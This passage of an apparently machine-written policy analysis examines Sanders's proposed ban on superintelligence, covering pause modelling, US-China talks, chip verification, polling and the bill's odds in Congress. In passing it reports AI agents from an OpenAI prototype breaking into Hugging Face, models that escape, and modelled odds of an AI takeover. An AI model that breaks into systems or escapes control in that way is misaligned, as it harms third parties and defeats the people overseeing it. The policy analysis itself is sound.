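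Safety research could also get far more computing power than it does now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its plan with a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute to make models more capable and 4 per cent for all its other research, including safety. Lifland and colleagues suggest the government could eventually require 25 per cent for safety. Companies would have to publish the results of that work, so a company that secretly used this computing time to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

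It is uncertain how much safer an American pause would make anyone. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and good regulation cuts that to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Most researchers would put the risk of takeover in such a race much lower. Larsen and Dean think an extra year would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

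### Why Anthropic's six weeks gained two or three days

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a small test of what a pause can do. The AI Futures Project expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6 per cent of the delay.

The group's model simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of the work. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. The forecasters estimate a measure's effect by comparing when AI would reach a given ability with the measure and without it.

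The delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, which should give the postponed AI a better starting point. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study Amodei's proposed wait before a new AI can help to build its successors. They found a similar weakness, because researchers would keep using the previous AI, which is only slightly worse.

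| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for making models more capable, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

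All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so a mistake in the model could affect several of them at once.

A national pause would do much more than Anthropic's delay. It would stop every American company, so no competitor could take the lead, and it would deprive Chinese developers of new American models to learn from. But the modelling also suggests that if researchers kept testing new algorithms on systems too small for Sanders's pause to cover, companies would be ready to train much better models as soon as it ended.

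### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Sanders has called for cooperation with China since at least the spring. Trump and Xi Jinping have since agreed to talk, but they have not agreed to slow AI development.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the White House's wording need not mean that the two governments reached an agreement specifically about superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. According to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails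 ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI down.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that under the dialogue due in November, the two countries would share their methods of testing advanced models but keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has said publicly who will staff the warning channel or what should happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Such a channel could have been useful in July if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, but only after OpenAI noticed the break-in.

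Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result, which Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was a promise to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

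China's leaders sound more willing than Trump to cooperate on regulating AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are out of control. These statements are encouraging, but China is behind and has an obvious interest in slowing the United States. A much better test would be whether China is willing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

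Chips are likely to be the hardest part of any deal. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the main remaining disputes. The controls help preserve the lead that would make an American pause safe, but they are also what China would most want the United States to give up.

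### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would start by counting chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that American firms design, so its records would show roughly how many exist. Each country would declare where its chips were, and inspectors would visit the data centres and compare the numbers. Only China could supply the records for chips from its own factories.

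Large data centres are difficult to hide. Training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in three months would take about 160,000 H100 chips. With their cooling, these would draw more than 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can spot buildings and power lines on that scale. But a thousand H100s could reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about ten months, using as much electricity as about a thousand American homes. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find such a site from space.

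China's ban on Bitcoin mining, which also uses warehouses full of computers, shows how much computing can stay hidden. Researchers at Cambridge University could find no mining in China in July 2021, soon after the ban. By September, about a fifth of the world's mining was apparently taking place there again, much of it in secret. To cover small sites, the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That would catch far more cheating but also put inspectors in many universities and ordinary businesses.

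Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Lifland and colleagues have described a future agreement in which governments modify data centres so that the centres can run models but not train them. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a few chips can answer a user's question. The distinction between training and running a model is becoming less clear, though, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and learn from its successes, and most of that work is running the model.

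Ways of checking compliance with a pause are not ready. If the United States and China had to stop suddenly, Lifland and colleagues think each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because nobody could verify a more limited restriction. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. Trump could do that without agreeing to a pause.

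### Reagan and Gorbachev

Sanders's favourite precedent is a good one in some respects. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to get rid of all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors visited each other's bases at short notice, and each country kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The two governments made the agreement work despite their deep distrust of each other. Advanced chips, like missiles or the enriched uranium in their warheads, can be made in only a few factories.

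The comparison with missile treaties fails in other ways. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be copied, and a thief can carry it away on a few hard drives. The chips that train a dangerous model also run software for hospitals and banks, whereas the missiles had no civilian use. And the number of chips needed for a given level of ability falls every year, so an agreement that was strict enough when signed would soon become too loose.

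The negotiations also took six years, including a Soviet walkout of more than a year. An American pause would give Sanders's negotiators about one year. Reagan got his treaty after deploying new missiles in Europe, so a Trump supporter could cite it as a precedent for building first and bargaining later.

Gorbachev tried something closer to Sanders's plan. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. John F. Kennedy had more success in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests, but they had been discussing one for years. Stopping first seems to help when the other side is almost ready to agree, and China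 doesn't yet seem to be.

An AI agreement should in one respect be easier to keep than a missile treaty. A country that cheated on the 1987 treaty gained a weapon it could control, but if Sanders is right, a country that secretly built superintelligence would lose control of it, and its people might die along with everyone else. Two governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat, so persuading Chinese officials of the danger could achieve as much as inspecting their data centres.

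### Work that moves abroad

AI development could also continue in countries other than China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and its partners are building a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi. After China banned Bitcoin mining, much of the industry moved abroad within months, and the American share rose to about 35 per cent by the end of August 2021. If AI companies moved as easily, a pause would deprive the United States of its AI industry and the power to regulate it, without making anyone much safer.

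American AI companies probably couldn't avoid a pause by moving abroad, because the United States can restrict chip exports and could apply the law to American companies and citizens wherever they work. The export rules of October 2022 set a precedent by barring Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and some American engineers left their jobs in China within days. But foreign researchers would be free to leave, and many of the best people in American AI companies are foreign. The bill's duty to coordinate with allies is therefore more urgent than it looks, since Britain or the United Arab Emirates could undo much of a pause by welcoming researchers who lost their jobs.

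### The jump when a pause ends

Factories would keep making chips during a pause, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. If the stock of chips doubles every year and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, then after one year companies could train a model with nearly six times as much effective compute as before the pause. After two years, they could use 32 times as much. A pause might then end in the kind of sudden leap that Sanders wants to prevent.

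This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't train with them. The new department could also raise the limit in steps. The problem is worse for an international agreement that lasts many years and then collapses. Lifland and colleagues compare the unused chips to dry tinder, and propose "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither country could gain by breaking the deal and using its stockpile.

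Sanders's March bill would limit this build-up better than his September bill, because it would stop the construction of data centres. But it would also shrink the American advantage in computing power, which is the country's best protection if China refuses to stop.

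## Public opinion and the chances in the next Congress

American voters have turned firmly against data centres in their own towns. Most want AI to develop more slowly, but far fewer want it to stop. Sanders's bill has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Sanders could get the bill a hearing and perhaps a vote, but he would need Republican votes to pass it and many more to override a veto.

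### The votes on data centres

Sanders said in December that voters had sent "an unmistakable message" in the midterm elections of 3 November. Giella quotes this straight after reporting the results of local votes on data centres, in which she counts 46 of 47 restrictions passing. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures, with the restrictions losing once. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), also found 41. On either count, the restrictions won about 98 per cent of the time.

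Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five more, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won the state's Senate race after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

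Towns that hold a vote on data centres are probably more hostile to them than most, but national polling also shows majority opposition. From 2 to 18 March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose an AI data centre in their area. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 per cent were opposed, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

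In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, mainly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. Reporters found similar motives in November. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs and local control, while Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, cites utility costs and pollution.

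Sanders is therefore right about the message, but that message supports his March bill to halt data-centre construction much more than his September bill on superintelligence. Someone who votes against a data centre because of its water use may be happy for OpenAI to build it elsewhere.

### Support for a pause or a ban

To show public support for the September bill, Sanders needs polls about AI itself. In the best known of these, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63 per cent up to two in three.

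Given a choice in the same poll, 48 per cent of respondents preferred to pause AI because it is already "good enough", while 31 per cent preferred to develop it further for its benefits. A pause had the support of 58 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 per cent of those who voted for Trump, so its appeal extends well beyond the left.

But respondents to that question could not choose a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks later, gave American adults four options. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who back a pause when the alternative is full speed seem willing to settle for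 a slowdown.

Pollsters have asked about banning superintelligence until it is safe. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should prove they can control AI smarter than humans before they build it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on superhuman AI until it is proven safe.

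| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI or keep developing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI | 30% stop until safety is evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% agree |
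| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Pause superhuman AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |

The 82 per cent figure probably overstates firm support. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody presents the other side, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. The institute learned more when it made voters choose between policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative they were tested against. In a Quinnipiac poll that did mention a drawback, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

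None of these polls measured support for a permanent ban or for imprisoning engineers who break it. The conditional ban resembles the one in the October 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. Sanders would have much better evidence of public support if his ban ended on the same terms.

### How much voters care

Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25 per cent thought so without putting AI among their two most important issues. That means only about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, barely more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did.

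Jain's poll predates the attack on Hugging Face, and interest has probably grown since. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. (Linley Sanders is a reporter, not the senator.) Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Trump's main argument against a pause, competition with China, is therefore weak with the public. The poll also found that 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI.

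Democrats can't count on benefiting from this, because few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The fear of extinction is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 to 44 per cent. If Republicans come to see extinction as a liberal worry, Sanders will find it harder to win over the Republican senators he needs.

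Sanders may do better by talking about control of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Some members of Congress have introduced bills to require one.

### The bill's path through Congress

The present Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed lapses. Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers. Fewer than 2 per cent of bills introduced in the 2023–24 Congress became law.

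The Senate version will probably return to the Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation. It made no progress there this autumn under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who has proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, is in line to replace him. She has long wanted federal AI standards, so a hearing is likely. But she has shown no sign of wanting a ban, and Microsoft and Amazon are based in her state.

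Sanders does not sit on the Commerce Committee. As chair of the HELP Committee, he could not send his own bill to the Senate floor, because AI development falls outside that committee's jurisdiction. But he could advance narrower bills about work, such as a 2025 proposal by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, to make large companies report the jobs they cut because of AI.

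His greater power would be to call witnesses. Gioino notes that the new majority will decide which chief executives have to testify, and Sanders has used that power aggressively before. In 2024 his committee subpoenaed Ralph de la Torre, the head of a bankrupt hospital chain. When de la Torre did not appear, the Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt, and he resigned within days. Sanders could question Altman or Zuckerberg under oath about job losses and about how often their models escape.

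If the Commerce Committee approved the bill, opponents could still filibuster it in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats and their independent allies need at least 51 seats for a majority, because Vice-President Vance breaks ties for the Republicans. With 51 seats, Sanders would need nine Republicans to end debate even if every Democrat and independent ally voted with him.

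Reconciliation, a special budget procedure, avoids the filibuster but is only for measures that mainly affect taxes and spending. Sanders's proposed tax on AI companies' stock might qualify, but a ban enforced with prison terms would not. His plan to give the public half of these companies could therefore have an easier route through the Senate than his plan to restrain them. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but they would have to want this bill or another one enough to give up the filibuster's protection the next time they are in the minority.

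The House has no filibuster, so Casar would need only a majority there. The Progressive Caucus he chairs has nearly 100 members, less than half of the 218 votes required when every member is present. He would have to persuade many moderate Democrats, some of whom have just won close races and may prefer a bill that is easier to defend.

Then the bill would go to Trump, who rejects limits on AI because he thinks the United States is in a race it can win. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A Democratic majority of 51 in the Senate would need 16 Republican votes, and a Democratic majority of 218 in the House would need 72. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill.

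The bill's realistic purpose before 2029 is to influence the next presidential election. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in September, when Republicans still controlled both chambers. The midterms have improved its chance of a vote far more than its chance of becoming law. Smaller measures could do better if their supporters attached them to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents rarely want to veto. The rules on American investment in Chinese AI became law that way in 2025.

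### Supporters, opponents and money

Sanders's firmest allies in Congress are progressives. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. El-Sayed replaces another Democrat, Gary Peters, so his election does not add to the party's seats. Two Democratic governors who may run for president have preferred regulation to a ban. According to Cappelletti, Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders released his bill, and Gavin Newsom of California had just ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

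Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees speak only for themselves, but they can help Sanders because they are hard to dismiss as people who don't understand the technology.

Sanders's best-known ally on the right is Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They attended the same conference on AI in September, and Axios reports that they both oppose data centres. Bannon also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. He has a large audience among Trump's supporters, so he could make it safer for a Republican senator to break with the president.

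Hawley is the most plausible Republican to do so. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. He has been willing to challenge the industry, but mandatory testing is much less restrictive than a permanent ban. Even with Hawley's support, Sanders could still be eight Republicans short.

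In July 2025 the Senate defied AI companies by voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. But many Republicans cared about states' rights and protecting children, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would treat a federal ban.

Companies that oppose strict rules have plenty of money to spend on elections. Leading the Future, the fund that Greg Brockman supports, raised $125 million in 2025. It follows the example of a cryptocurrency fund that spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat then-Senator Sherrod Brown. Brown's return this year, after a campaign against data centres, suggests that money does not always decide these contests. Sanders wrote in the spring that the AI industry had spent its political money to ensure that the government "does nothing". That claim is too sweeping, because Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026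 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The December speech drew little public response from either party. Giella's report quotes no other member of Congress, and senators had no vote that required them to take sides. Gioino presents the speech as a preview of what Democrats plan for 2027, but Robert Garcia and Jim Himes, two House Democrats she quotes, were talking about investigations rather than a ban on superintelligence. The conservative site Townhall covered the speech without obvious hostility. The summary attached to *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (Bolt, 2026) describes Sanders, in terms he might use himself, as urging a ban "to protect humanity".

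### Three rival bills

Members of Congress who want to regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence can choose from three main proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

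| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on the pace of AI |
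| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | An immediate pause and a permanent ban |

Trahan's bill would require the least of companies. It would still let the government block a dangerous model, a power no federal law clearly grants now, but it omits the binding standards that voters preferred in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

Schiff's bill would require approval before a model is released, much as the government requires for medicines, and this would give companies a strong reason to make their models safe. But release may be too late for a check, because most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A requirement that applied only to released models would not have covered them.

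The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem better, because evaluators working inside a company could watch its models during training and testing. Its liability rule would also make developers pay when a model does someone unintended harm, as happened to Hugging Face. It is the closest of the three to what Amodei has proposed, and its power to limit the growth of AI's abilities could achieve some of what Sanders wants from a pause.

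The draft's weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Trump signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office. At the rate METR has measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. Sanders's pause would begin at once, which is its clearest advantage over the SAFE AI Act, but the Act would still do more if it passed and the pause did not.

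All three rival bills face the same filibuster and president as Sanders's bill. They have a better chance than his because a Republican could vote for testing or liability without voting to stop American companies while Chinese ones continue. Sanders may help them by making them look moderate. He could also hurt them if progressives refuse to support anything short of a ban, since a bill that needs nine Republican votes can't pass if it loses many Democrats.
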